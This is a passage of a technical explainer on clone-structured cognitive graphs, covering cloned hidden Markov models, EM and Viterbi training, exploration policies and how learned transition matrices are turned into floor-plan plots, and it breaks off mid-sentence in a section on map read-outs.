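# Clone-structured cognitive graphs as world models that can be drawn and inspected

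## Cognitive maps, ambiguous observations and hidden Markov models

A clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG) is a probabilistic model that learns a map of an environment from a sequence of observations and actions, without coordinates or built-in geometry. Researchers at the AI company Vicarious proposed it as an account of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. The learned parameters form a graph, and for small environments a plot of that graph often looks like a floor plan. Much of the interest in CSCGs comes from this resemblance.

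In *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (2021), George, Rikhye and colleagues simulate an agent that wanders at random for 50,000 steps through a room of 48 cells, six by eight. Each cell has one of four colours, so a colour occurs in twelve cells on average and does not tell the agent where it is. The training data consist of these colours and the agent's moves, which are recorded as integers, with nothing to link action 0 to "north". When George and colleagues trained a CSCG on these data and plotted its transitions, the plot showed the six-by-eight grid, with each node in the colour of its cell and joined to its neighbours. They call the recovery perfect, though in the plot's caption they acknowledge a few redundant nodes, which they attribute to slight imperfections in learning. In their methods section, they count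 exactly 48 states in use along the most probable path.

Simpler methods do badly on such data. A model that predicts the next colour from the present colour alone cannot fit the walk, because a dozen brown cells each have different surroundings. Memorising stretches of the walk does not help much either. With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a million possible ten-step sequences, so the same one rarely repeats.

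### Maps, world models and aliased observations

The idea of a cognitive map comes from the psychologist Edward Tolman. Rats that had explored a maze could find shortcuts to a reward and work out a new route when the old one was blocked. Tolman concluded that the brain holds an internal model of the world, which an animal can use to predict the consequences of its actions, even on routes it has never taken (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026, *The hippocampus as a generative model*). AI researchers call this kind of model a world model. Later work found place cells in the rodent hippocampus, neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular location, and O'Keefe and Nadel took them to be the neural form of Tolman's map.

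How an animal could acquire such a map is less obvious. Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Space is a latent sequence* that animals can't sense coordinates directly, so they have to build the concept of a location from sensations and movements, and the same sensation can occur at many locations. An observation is aliased if it occurs in more than one place or context and so doesn't identify which one it came from. All four colours in the 48-cell room are aliased.

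The learner therefore has to split one observation into several states whenever its occurrences lead to different futures. It also has to merge different histories that lead to the same place, or it would end up with a list of everything that ever happened to it. George and colleagues treat splitting and merging as a single problem, and most of the design of the CSCG follows from this.

### Hidden states and clones

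Suppose the world contains only two sequences, A-C-E and B-C-D, which are equally frequent. In a first-order Markov chain, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the present symbol. Trained on these sequences, the chain learns that C is followed by E or D with equal probability. At C, it has no record of whether the sequence began with A or B. Starting from A, it therefore gives A-C-D and A-C-E a probability of one half each, although A-C-D never occurs.

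The repair is to make two copies of C. One copy, C₁, receives the arrow from A, and the other, C₂, receives the arrow from B. Relearning the outgoing arrows then gives

$$P(E\mid C_1)=1,\qquad P(D\mid C_2)=1,$$

and the probability of A-C-D falls to zero. The next state still depends only on the present state. What has changed is that the identity of the present state now carries the relevant part of the past.

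Both copies look the same from outside, since each shows up in the data as a plain C. The state has become hidden, and the model is now a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM has hidden states $z_n$, which follow one another according to transition probabilities, and observations $x_n$, which the states produce according to emission probabilities. Write $\pi(z)$ for the probability of starting in state $z$, $T(z,z')$ for the probability of moving from $z$ to $z'$, and $e(z,x)$ for the probability that $z$ emits $x$. A sequence $\mathbf{x}$ of $N$ observations and the sequence $\mathbf{z}$ of states behind it then have the joint probability

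$$P(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{z})=\pi(z_1)\,e(z_1,x_1)\prod_{n=2}^{N}T(z_{n-1},z_n)\,e(z_n,x_n).$$

In an ordinary HMM any state may emit any observation with some probability, and training adjusts the emissions along with the transitions. A cloned HMM fixes the emissions in advance: every hidden state emits exactly one observation, always the same one, and several states may share it. The states that share an observation are its clones. The emission terms are then 1 for the clones of the observed symbol and 0 for all other states, and they drop out of the formula:

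$$P(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{\mathbf{z}}\pi(z_1)\prod_{n=2}^{N}T(z_{n-1},z_n),$$

where the sum runs only over those state sequences in which every $z_n$ is a clone of $x_n$. Apart from the starting probabilities, everything that the model learns is in its transitions.

Despite this restriction, any ordinary HMM can be rewritten as a cloned HMM with more states, as Dedieu, Gothoskar and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning higher-order sequential structure with cloned HMMs*. With the same number of states, a cloned HMM is less expressive than an ordinary one, but training it takes less computation and is less likely to settle on a poor solution.

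Different histories of an observation can share a clone if they have the same continuation. Raju and colleagues give the example of three sequences, A-D-E, B-D-E and C-D-F. D occurs in three contexts, but two of them have the same continuation, so two clones of D are enough. A longer memory does not necessarily need more clones. Dedieu and colleagues built a small machine in which a 0 guarantees a 1 eight steps later and a 2 guarantees a 3 eight steps later, with partly random symbols in between. Two clones of each intervening symbol are enough, one for stretches that began with 0 and one for those that began with 2. A model that predicts from a fixed window of recent symbols would have to account for every sequence that could fill the gap.

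A CSCG is a cloned HMM with the agent's actions added. George and colleagues write the transition term as $P(z_{n+1},a_n\mid z_n)$, the probability that the agent in state $z_n$ takes action $a_n$ and ends up in state $z_{n+1}$. Raju and colleagues write the same quantity as a product, $P(z_{n+1}\mid z_n,a_n)\,P(a_n\mid z_n)$. Because the model includes the probabilities of actions, it can also learn which moves are possible from a state, for instance that the agent can't walk through a wall.

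The clones form a graph in which each node is a clone and each directed edge is a possible move, labelled with an action and a probability. If each of the four colours in the 48-cell room had only one clone, the graph would have four nodes and the model would be a first-order chain over colours. An exact representation of the room needs 48 clones across the four colours, one for each cell.

### From data compression to the hippocampus

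Cloning began as a technique for compressing files. Dynamic Markov coding, which Cormack and Horspool published in 1987, starts from a small chain and splits a state whenever the statistics suggest that it is mixing different contexts. Researchers in several fields have since developed the idea independently, including for models of birdsong. The weakness of this method is that it chooses splits greedily, one at a time. George and colleagues write that the number of cloned states grows out of control on sequences that mix long-range structure with stretches of little or no structure.

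Dedieu and colleagues reversed the procedure by giving each symbol a set of clones at the outset and using expectation maximization, a standard training algorithm, to determine how the clones were used. Most of their experiments were on English text, one character at a time, and involved no spatial environment or agent. Two years later an overlapping group at Vicarious added actions, called the result a clone-structured cognitive graph, and used it to reproduce a range of findings about hippocampal neurons. The 2022 preprint by Raju and colleagues extended this work to about a dozen experiments on the hippocampus. A journal version, Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2024), appeared in *Science Advances* with the shorter subtitle "A theory of the hippocampus".

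The preprint also changed the model's name to clone-structured *causal* graph, although the caption to its first figure still uses "cognitive". Both names remained in use. Guntupalli and colleagues (2023) kept "cognitive" in *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning*, while Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023) used "causal" a few months later in *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*. Papers on active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, also differ. *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* (2023) uses the old name, and *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) uses the new one. The abbreviation and the basic model are the same in all of these papers.

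The argument for the word "causal" is that an edge describes what happens when the agent performs an action. Raju and colleagues connect this to the formal theory of interventions. The argument seems reasonable for a random walk, where the agent chooses its moves without regard to where they lead. It is less clear what the word adds when the model processes text, because the only "action" is moving to the next word.

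Most recently, in *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences*, Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026) train the graph by gradient descent, the method used to train ordinary neural networks. This lets the graph learn together with a network that processes images.

### What "readable" can mean

Researchers have described these models as interpretable since this line of work began. Dedieu and colleagues contrasted the "inscrutable internal representations" of recurrent neural networks with the more interpretable representations of HMMs. George and colleagues ended their paper by recommending CSCGs for "explicit representations that are easy to interpret and manipulate". Swaminathan and colleagues make the strongest claim, that CSCGs are interpretable and transformer-based large language models are not. Nikzad and colleagues describe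 the transition matrix as the map itself and call it intrinsically interpretable, though they also say that the original algorithm was shown to work in static and relatively small environments.

These claims matter to people who worry that AI modelled on the brain would be opaque. A system that learned much as a brain does could end up with knowledge in a form that nobody designed or can read. This worry is relevant here because George and colleagues present the hippocampus as a source of insight for building artificial general intelligence. The problem would be smaller if people could inspect one part of such a system, its world model, as they would a street map.

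"Interpretable" covers several properties, and a model can have one without the others. A model is *explicit* if its parameters are all transition probabilities between discrete states, which a person can look up one by one. A CSCG is explicit by construction. Whatever the environment and however the training went, a person can read a row of a table to find out what follows a given clone after a given action. This applies only to the graph. In the system of Nikzad and colleagues, an ordinary neural network turns images into symbols, and its weights are as hard to read as those of any other neural network.

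A graph is *drawable* if a person can see its structure in a plot. An explicit model is not necessarily drawable. The text models of Dedieu and colleagues have 30,000 states and 0.9 billion parameters. About 99 per cent of the parameters can be set to zero without harming the predictions, but some nine million remain, and the paper shows a handful of fragments that spell words or parts of words. A drawable map can also come from a model that is not explicit. Nikzad and colleagues cite a transformer from which other researchers extracted readable maps after training, although the network's own working representation remained dense.

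The third property applies to individual states. A state is *nameable* if a person can correctly say what it stands for. In the plot of the 48-cell room, the obvious name for a node is a location, such as "third cell from the left in the top row". Raju and colleagues object to this reading. They argue that a clone stands for an observation together with the sequences that lead up to it, and that the location is "purely an interpretive convenience for the experimenter". The plot looks the same under either reading, so even a clear drawing is not enough to determine which is correct.

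States can have good names even in a graph too big to draw. In an example from Swaminathan and colleagues, the word "bank" has one clone in "river bank resort" and another in "one bank robber". A reader can tell the two apart from the neighbouring words alone. For a room, the experimenter can take the names from a floor plan. Nalluru and colleagues expect more difficulty with experiences like a conversation with a coworker, because the hidden causes of such experiences do not line up with the familiar dimensions of space and time.

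## How the graph is learned from a walk

Training a CSCG means searching for transition probabilities that make a recorded walk as probable as possible. The record consists of the observations $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and the moves $a_1,\dots,a_{N-1}$ between them. Let $C(x)$ be the set of clones of symbol $x$, and let $T(z,a,z')$ be the probability that an agent in state $z$ takes action $a$ and arrives in state $z'$. George and colleagues then give the joint probability of observations and actions as

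$$P(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})=\sum_{z_1\in C(x_1)}\cdots\sum_{z_N\in C(x_N)}\pi(z_1)\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}T(z_n,a_n,z_{n+1}).$$

Each term of the sum corresponds to one possible route through the hidden states. If we knew the true route, we could learn the transition probabilities by counting how often each transition occurs and dividing by the total. But the route is hidden, and inferring it requires those same probabilities. Expectation maximization (EM) starts with random probabilities, then alternates between inferring the route and re-estimating the probabilities.

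### One round of EM

The first half of a round, the E-step, asks how likely each hidden transition is under the present probabilities. There are $M^N$ routes if every symbol has $M$ clones, far too many to list, but two sweeps along the walk are enough. The forward message $\alpha_n(z)$ is the probability of everything recorded up to step $n$ with the agent then in state $z$:

$$\alpha_1(z)=\pi(z),\qquad \alpha_{n+1}(z')=\sum_{z\in C(x_n)}\alpha_n(z)\,T(z,a_n,z')\quad\text{for } z'\in C(x_{n+1}).$$

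The backward message $\beta_n(z)$ is the probability of everything recorded after step $n$, given that the agent is in $z$ at that step:

$$\beta_N(z)=1,\qquad \beta_n(z)=\sum_{z'\in C(x_{n+1})}T(z,a_n,z')\,\beta_{n+1}(z').$$

Together they give the probability that the agent made the transition from $z$ to $z'$ at step $n$:

$$\xi_n(z,z')=\frac{\alpha_n(z)\,T(z,a_n,z')\,\beta_{n+1}(z')}{\sum_{u\in C(x_n)}\sum_{v\in C(x_{n+1})}\alpha_n(u)\,T(u,a_n,v)\,\beta_{n+1}(v)}.$$

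If the agent went from a brown cell to a green one, this formula divides one whole transition among all pairs of a brown clone and a green clone. The second half of the round, the M-step, adds up these fractions as if they were ordinary counts and normalizes each row:

$$T_{\text{new}}(z,a,z')=\frac{\sum_{n:\,a_n=a}\xi_n(z,z')}{\sum_{a'}\sum_{z''}\sum_{n:\,a_n=a'}\xi_n(z,z'')}.$$

The probabilities of all pairs of action and destination from a given state sum to one. A round of expectation-maximization (EM) never makes the recorded walk less probable, and training stops when the gains become negligible. Nikzad and colleagues report that gradient descent reproduces the behaviour of the EM-trained model, but EM is still used.

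The backward sweep uses later observations to resolve ambiguity in earlier ones. Suppose an agent crosses six identical cells and then reaches a recognisable corner. The corner is evidence about all six cells, and EM uses it to revise the counts for each. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* contrasts this with the usual learning method in active inference, where the agent updates its belief about its present state as observations come in but does not revise its beliefs about earlier states.

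Restricting the messages to the clones of the observed symbols also reduces computation. An ordinary HMM with $H$ states considers every pair of states at every step, which takes time proportional to $H^2N$. A cloned HMM uses only the $M\times M$ block of the transition matrix that links the two observed symbols, so the time is proportional to $M^2N$. With $E$ symbols, $H=ME$, so computation falls by a factor of $E^2$. For text in 27 characters, that would be a factor of 729 if every character had the same number of clones. For a room of a given size, the reduction is smallest when there are few colours, because each colour then needs more clones. The transition matrix can still take up memory proportional to $H^2$ in the worst case, but blocks for symbols that never follow each other don't need to be stored.

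### Separating two clones by hand

Two equally frequent sequences, A-C-E and B-C-D, show how EM separates clones. The example has no actions, and C has two clones. Suppose that, after random initialization, A goes to C₁ with probability 0.6 and to C₂ with probability 0.4, and that these probabilities are reversed for B. Each clone goes to D with probability 0.5 and to E with probability 0.5.

In the first E-step, the route A-C₁-E has weight $0.6\times0.5=0.30$ and the route A-C₂-E has weight $0.4\times0.5=0.20$. The posterior probability of C₁ is therefore 0.6, the same as before, since the outgoing arrows don't yet distinguish the clones. By the same calculation, B-C-D passes through C₁ with probability 0.4. The M-step then gives C₁ an expected count of 0.6 for E and 0.4 for D, so the new outgoing probabilities are

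$$T(C_1,E)=0.6,\qquad T(C_1,D)=0.4,$$

and the reverse for C₂. The slight preference in the incoming arrows has spread to the outgoing ones.

In the second round, both ends of the route favour C₁. The weights are $0.6\times0.6=0.36$ and $0.4\times0.4=0.16$, so the posterior rises to $0.36/0.52\approx0.69$. From here on, the incoming and outgoing arrows have the same odds, and multiplying them squares the odds each round.

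| Round | Odds of C₁ over C₂ in A-C-E | Posterior of C₁ | Probability of E after A-C, once the round is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5.06 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

After four rounds the model has almost eliminated the false sequence A-C-D. Most of the improvement comes late, so stopping after two rounds would leave a model that had hardly learned anything.

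If training starts from exactly even probabilities, with A and B each going to both clones with probability 0.5, every posterior is 0.5, the M-step returns the same probabilities, and the clones stay identical. The clones also fail to separate if A and B are both more likely to go to C₁ by the same margin and the outgoing arrows are even, because separation depends on a difference between the two contexts. Training therefore starts from random values, and the result can depend on them. For a maze of sixteen connected rooms, George and colleagues used 1,000 random restarts.

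### Duplicate nodes, pseudocounts and Viterbi training

A graph can fit the data perfectly and still contain duplicate nodes. If one node in a finished map is replaced with two copies that have the same outgoing probabilities, and the incoming probability is divided between them in any proportion, every walk remains exactly as probable as before. A 60-node graph can therefore fit a walk through a 48-cell room as well as the 48-node floor plan does, and maximum likelihood alone gives no reason to prefer the floor plan. Duplicates also occur in practice. Dedieu and colleagues remark that EM tends to overuse the clones, and George and colleagues found redundant clones in a T-shaped maze.

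One remedy is a pseudocount, a small constant $\kappa$ that the M-step adds to every expected count before it normalizes the rows:

$$T_{\text{new}}(z,a,z')\propto\kappa+\sum_{n:\,a_n=a}\xi_n(z,z').$$

The pseudocount keeps every transition probability above zero, so one unexpected observation can't make an entire walk impossible. George and colleagues also found that it improves convergence and removes redundant clones.

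The settings for one 48-cell room show why the pseudocounts might discourage duplicate clones. The room has 20 different symbols with 20 clones each, the walk has 10,000 steps and $\kappa$ is 0.01. With 400 states and four actions, each state has 1,600 possible outgoing transitions, so the pseudocounts amount to 16 imaginary visits per state. The agent visits each cell about 208 times. If one clone represents a cell, 93 per cent of that clone's outgoing probability goes to transitions that occur in the data. If two clones share the visits equally, the figure falls to 87 per cent for each, so the duplicate makes the predictions worse. If the visits are shared unequally, the clone with fewer visits is at a further disadvantage.

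No symbol in this room needed more than seven clones. The graph was almost perfect after at most 100 rounds of EM. George and colleagues then set the pseudocount to zero and switched to Viterbi training, after which no duplicates remained.

Viterbi training replaces the fractional counts with whole ones. It finds the Viterbi path, which is the most probable sequence of hidden states given the observations and actions, counts the transitions along it, re-estimates the probabilities and repeats. In the A-C-E example, one round from the same start would assign the C in every A-C-E to C₁ and the C in every B-C-D to C₂. The transition probabilities would become exactly 1 and 0, values that EM only approaches. *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) describes a few rounds of Viterbi training as an optional last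 step that makes the transitions exactly sparse. Using it from the beginning would be riskier on a long walk, because a random start makes many of the early guesses wrong, and a transition that receives no count drops to zero and stays there.

The graph of the four-colour room was learned in a similar way, using a pseudocount of 0.002, 1,000 rounds of EM and then Viterbi training. So these graphs are tidy partly because of training choices, even before anyone prunes them for display.

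### What fixing the emissions contributes

HMMs with many more states than symbols can represent long dependencies, but training them often ends in a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists. Dedieu and colleagues tested whether fixed emissions help on a family of small machines like the one with the eight-step dependency. Each cycle has $3k$ symbols, and the first determines the last. They measured performance in bits per symbol, the average number of binary digits needed to encode each symbol using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The values are averages over ten runs.

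| $k$ | Clones allowed per symbol | Cloned HMM, standard EM | Cloned HMM, online EM | Ordinary HMM | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.657 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.556 | 0.446 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.418 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

The models that failed did not retain the opening symbol of each cycle, which determines the closing one. For $k=3$, a cycle of nine symbols contains four coin flips, one for the opening symbol and three in the gap, so no model can average less than $4/9\approx0.444$ bits per symbol. A model that does not retain the opening symbol has to guess the closing one, which adds a fifth bit and raises the average to $5/9\approx0.556$. The ordinary HMM and the cloned HMM with standard EM both ended at exactly this value. For $k=4$ and $k=5$, the excess is again one bit per cycle.

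With standard EM, holding the emissions fixed made a difference only for $k=2$. Online EM helped with the longer gaps. It updates the transition matrix after every batch of 400 symbols and gives older batches less weight. Dedieu and colleagues trained the ordinary HMM only with standard EM, so for longer gaps their comparison can't separate the effect of the fixed emissions from that of the training method.

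Their other test, on strings of correctly nested parentheses and brackets, gives clearer evidence for fixed emissions. The cloned HMM did better than the ordinary HMM even with standard EM. At a nesting depth of two, the cloned HMM reached the optimum of 1.053 bits, while the ordinary HMM reached 1.178. At a depth of three, the cloned HMM reached 1.172 and the ordinary HMM reached 1.384, with an optimum of 1.130. The ordinary HMM ran for only a few tens of iterations because of convergence problems, which may account for some of the gap.

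Extra clones make local optima easier to escape. Two clones per symbol are enough in theory for every machine in the table, but Dedieu and colleagues allowed three for $k=4$ and four for $k=5$. Even then, only some $k=5$ runs reached the optimum. For brackets nested two deep, three clones are enough in theory, but online EM needed four and standard EM at least six.

The evidence that EM works in rooms is mainly experimental, because the theory behind these results fits rooms only loosely. Dedieu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, EM for a cloned HMM converges to a small region around the best solution, with a tighter bound than for an ordinary HMM. One assumption is that any state can follow any other with positive probability, but an agent in a room can't move directly between most pairs of cells. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues cite a different result, that HMMs with surplus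 states are easier to learn if their transitions are very sparse and contain no probable short cycles. A room's transitions are sparse, but they contain many short cycles, since an agent that chooses among four directions at random steps straight back about a quarter of the time.

### Large uniform rooms and missing actions

Learning is easiest when observations are distinctive. If every cell had its own colour, one clone per colour would be enough and EM would finish in a single step. George and colleagues varied the number of randomly placed colours in the six-by-eight room. They recovered the room exactly with four or more colours, but not with fewer.

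A room with a uniform interior is harder to learn. Only the cells near the walls produce distinct observations, and an agent in the middle can take many steps without seeing anything new. George and colleagues still recovered the layout of such a room measuring six by eight. In a nine-by-eleven room, the model represented the periphery well but could not distinguish a few locations in the middle. Each observation had 70 clones, which is enough in theory, so a shortage of clones was not the cause.

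George and colleagues call this degradation graceful. This is true for prediction, because confusing two cells in a large uniform area rarely changes the next observation. It is less reassuring for someone reading the map, because the plot of the larger room looks almost perfect even though one path between two distinct observations has six identical nodes where the room has seven cells. The reader can notice the error only by counting the nodes and comparing them with the true floor plan.

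George and colleagues report that removing the actions from the training data also hurts learning, and the model then learns the layout only partly. Without actions, the record shows which observations follow which, but not whether two steps went in the same direction or in opposite ones. Actions matter less after training, because a model trained with them can still make predictions when they are missing by summing over all the moves the agent could have made.

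### A clone budget fixed in advance

In all these experiments the number of clones is set before training, which avoids the greedy splitting of earlier methods. Dedieu and colleagues show why this matters with a sequence that strings together "ab" and "(ab)" at random. To predict the closing parenthesis, a model's state at b must record whether there was an opening one before a. Splitting a alone doesn't help, because both copies still lead to the same b, and splitting b alone doesn't help, because both copies follow the same a and can't be told apart. Only splitting both at once improves the fit, so a method that tries one split at a time never finds this solution, while EM with enough clones finds it readily.

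Someone has to choose how many clones each symbol gets. Dedieu and colleagues suggest allocating them in proportion to the symbol's frequency. A model with one clone for every occurrence could memorise the sequence, while a model with too few has to merge places that differ. George and colleagues regard the limit as a useful bottleneck that encourages the model to reuse clones, but the surplus clones that help EM escape local optima also loosen it.

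For a room, the most frequent colour needs at least as many clones as there are cells of that colour, so the experimenter has to estimate how large the environment could be. In the four-colour room, twelve clones per colour would be enough if the colours were evenly distributed, and George and colleagues allowed 20. (They give the total as 360 states, although 20 clones for each of four colours make 80. Both numbers leave a surplus.) *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* uses an environment with 105 locations and six colours, which needs an average of 17 to 18 clones per colour. An agent in a building of unknown size has no such estimate. Online EM lets it learn from an endless stream of observations, but doesn't add clones when they run out.

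### Exploring for information

A random walk is also a slow way to collect data. Suppose one action moves the agent a step forward along a corridor and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random needs 2,046 moves on average to reach the end of a ten-step corridor, and about two million for a twenty-step one.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, by then at Google DeepMind, add a policy for choosing informative actions to the CSCG. EM produces a single estimate of each transition probability, with no record of how certain it is. Their method, eFeX, keeps a probability distribution over the possible values instead. Let $t$ be the unknown vector of destination probabilities for action $a$ in state $z$. The belief about $t$ is a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the number of times that the agent has reached each destination plus a small constant $\alpha$. The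 value of trying the action is the expected gain in information about $t$,

$$u(z,a)=H(\mathbb{E}[t])-\mathbb{E}[H(t)],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is the total uncertainty about where the agent will end up. The second is the part that would remain even if the agent knew the true probabilities.

With two possible destinations and $\alpha=1$, an untried action has a value of 0.193 nats. After ten trials that all led to the same place, the value falls to 0.035. After ten trials split evenly between the two destinations, it is only slightly higher, at 0.040, even though either destination is equally likely on the next trial. The agent therefore doesn't keep returning to a transition just because it is random.

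The most informative action may be several steps away, so eFeX treats $u$ as a reward and plans a route towards high values. When observations are aliased, the agent doesn't know which transitions it has made, so eFeX takes them from the Viterbi path under the current graph. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues report that eFeX recovers graphs exponentially faster than naive exploration in various difficult layouts. However, it counts transitions as if the decoded path were certain. Early on, when the graph is still poor, a wrong path could make the agent confident about transitions it never made.

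### Maps that grow

*Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* (de Tinguy, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2024) replaces the fixed budget of states with a small map that grows as the agent explores. The agent tracks its position by adding up its moves, and in each room it predicts where the four directions would lead. If a direction is free of obstacles and leads to a position that is not yet on the map, the agent adds a state for that position before going there. It heads for unvisited rooms because it expects to gain information there.

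De Tinguy and colleagues compared this agent with CSCGs in small mazes where each room appears as a single floor colour. They counted the steps until the learned transitions matched the true ones with at least 60 per cent confidence, and averaged the counts over 20 runs. Some of the CSCGs received only the colour, and others received the true position as well.

| Maze | Fewest steps to visit every room | Growing map | CSCG, colour only | CSCG, colour and position |
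|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 rooms | 11 | 14.4 | 231.9 | 221.3 |
| 3 × 3, repeated colours | 11 | 18.1 | 376.3 | 201.5 |
| 4 × 4, repeated colours | 15 | 48.9 | 509.5 | 387.5 |
| T-maze, repeated colours | 9.5 | 14.3 | 592.5 | 282.7 |

The differences are large, but the two kinds of agent are solving different problems. The growing map relies on built-in geometry that specifies how each move changes the agent's position, whereas a CSCG has to learn what its moves do. Knowing the position also removes most of the ambiguity that clones are there to resolve. Giving the CSCG the position as an extra observation reduces the growing map's advantage but doesn't eliminate it, because the CSCG still has to learn which position each move leads to.

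The 60 per cent criterion probably helps the growing map too. If every pair of neighbouring rooms in the three-by-three maze has a door, there are 24 directed transitions, so an agent that finishes in about 14 steps can't have tried them all and must have predicted the rest. De Tinguy and colleagues acknowledge that predicted connections can be false and give them less weight than observed ones. The CSCGs explored at random or with a navigation method that did not seek out unexplored rooms. The comparison does not include a CSCG with the exploration policy of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which would have been a stronger baseline.

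Adding a state only when the agent predicts a new position also limits what the map can represent. Unlike a CSCG, the agent does not give a known place a second state for a different context.

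## How the learned matrix becomes a picture

Training produces a large table of transition probabilities. Turning this table into a plot that looks like a floor plan requires choosing, after training, which states to show, which transitions to draw and where to put the nodes. These choices can make the same model look like a tidy grid or a tangle.

### From 360 states to 48

George and colleagues use 360 states to model the four-colour room. With four actions, the model has 360 × 360 × 4 = 518,400 transition probabilities. The pseudocount keeps them all above zero during EM, so a plot of all non-zero transitions would join every state to every other and look the same for any room.

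After 1,000 rounds of EM on the 50,000 steps, George and colleagues computed the Viterbi path, which passed through only 48 different states. A plot can omit the other 312 because the path never uses them.

The size of this reduction is uncertain, because the total of 360 conflicts with the 20 clones per colour that George and colleagues also report. *Latent cause inference as an efficient and flexible learning rule* (Yoo, Zhou and Bornstein, 2024) gives a third number for the original model, 70 clones per colour or 280 in total. The discrepancy does not affect the figure of 48, which is also the number of cells in the room.

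Viterbi training then sets unused transitions to zero, which removes their edges from the graph. In a six-by-eight room, 82 pairs of cells are neighbours, so a perfect map has 164 one-way moves between cells, while the full table has entries for 129,600 ordered pairs of states. George and colleagues converted the matrix into a directed graph with their own scripts and gave each node the colour that its state emits. The node colours are always correct because the model fixes in advance which clones belong to which colour.

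Some of the plots involve more processing. The plot of a maze with two overlapping routes uses Infomap, an algorithm that finds groups of nodes in which a random walk tends to stay for a long time. The plot of a maze of sixteen connected rooms shows each group as a single node. Infomap divided some of the rooms into two or three groups, so a node in this plot does not always stand for a whole room.

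### Where the nodes go on the page

The matrix contains no coordinates, so a layout algorithm must supply them. George and colleagues used the built-in functions of igraph, a software library for graphs, but do not name the layout. By default, igraph picks one based on the number of nodes and edges. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024) extracts similar maps from a different kind of model and names the Kamada-Kawai algorithm for some of its plots. igraph's *Visualisation of graphs* describes this algorithm as a "spring" layout based on classical physics.

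In this layout, a spring connects every pair of nodes, whether or not they share an edge. The natural length of the spring is proportional to $d_{ij}$, the number of edges on the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$. If $p_i$ is the position of node $i$ on the page, $L$ the desired length of one edge and $K$ a constant, the total energy of the springs is

$$E=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i<j}\frac{K}{d_{ij}^{2}}\bigl(\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert-L\,d_{ij}\bigr)^2.$$

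The algorithm moves the nodes until it can't reduce $E$ any further. Dividing by $d_{ij}^2$ makes the springs between distant nodes weaker.

In a room of two by two cells, neighbouring cells are one move apart and diagonally opposite cells are two moves apart, so with $L=1$ the springs have rest lengths of 1 and 2. No square puts all six springs at rest, because a square with sides of 1 has diagonals of only 1.41. The energy is lowest for a square with sides of about 1.08, which stretches the sides a little to bring the diagonals closer to 2. In the six-by-eight room, opposite corners are 12 moves apart but only 8.6 cell widths apart in a straight line, so the springs push the corners outwards.

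Another common layout, Fruchterman-Reingold, uses forces instead of springs with set lengths. All nodes repel each other with force $k^2/r$ at distance $r$, and nodes that share an edge also attract each other with force $r^2/k$. If the graph has only two nodes and they are connected, the forces balance at distance $k$.

Under either method, the model determines which nodes are adjacent, and the layout determines the distances and angles between them. An action that moved the agent ten metres would get the same target length as one that moved it one metre. The orientation is also arbitrary, because rotating or mirroring the whole plot leaves the energy unchanged. East and west may therefore be swapped, and only the action labels on the edges can show this.

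Even so, a plot that looks like the room is good evidence that the adjacencies are right, because the layout algorithm isn't given the room's shape. A single false edge between opposite corners of the six-by-eight room would cut the distance between them from 12 moves to one. It would also shorten the paths between many other pairs of cells, and the layout would bend the grid to bring the corners together.

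The evidence is weaker if the experimenter places the nodes by hand. In one plot, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues put each node at the true position where it was most often active. Nikzad and colleagues include a similar plot without the transitions. Such plots show which state corresponds to which cell, but the outline of the room would appear even if every learned transition were wrong.

### Two read-outs of the same matrix

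Nikzad and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much the choice of edges matters. They trained their gradient-based version on four environments. The observations were images of handwritten digits, which a neural network converted to symbols. They then read out a map in two ways and compared each map with the true floor plan.

To make the comparison, they first assign states to places. They decode a new walk of $T$ steps and count how often state $s$ is active while the agent is at place $g$. Call this count $n(s,g)$. Each state then goes to the place where it was active most often, $\chi(s)=\arg\max_g n(s,g)$. How cleanly states correspond to places is the purity,

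$$\text{Purity}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}p(s),\qquad p(s)=\frac{n(s,\chi(s))}{n(s)},$$

where $m$ is the number of different states on the decoded path, $n(s)$ is the number of steps at which state $s$ is active, and $p(s)$ is the share of those steps that the agent spends at the state's assigned place. A state that is active 90 times in one cell and 10 times in another contributes 0.9. A second version, $\sum_s n(s,\chi(s))/T$, gives more weight to states with more visits. In a six-by-six room with a uniform interior, the unweighted purity was 0.83 and the weighted purity 0.95, so the states that mix several places are mostly ones with few visits.

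Duplicate clones do not lower purity, since ten clones of the same cell can all be perfectly pure. Nikzad and colleagues report that a typical place has 1.5 to 1.7 clones. Their largest environment has 87 places and 150 clones, which allows an average of at most about 1.7 per place, so training seems to have left few clones unused. In the EM-trained model, by contrast, 48 states were enough for 48 cells.

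The simpler read-out projects every transition onto the floor plan. The weight of an edge from place $g$ to place $g'$ is the largest transition probability, under any action, from any state assigned to $g$ to any state assigned to $g'$:

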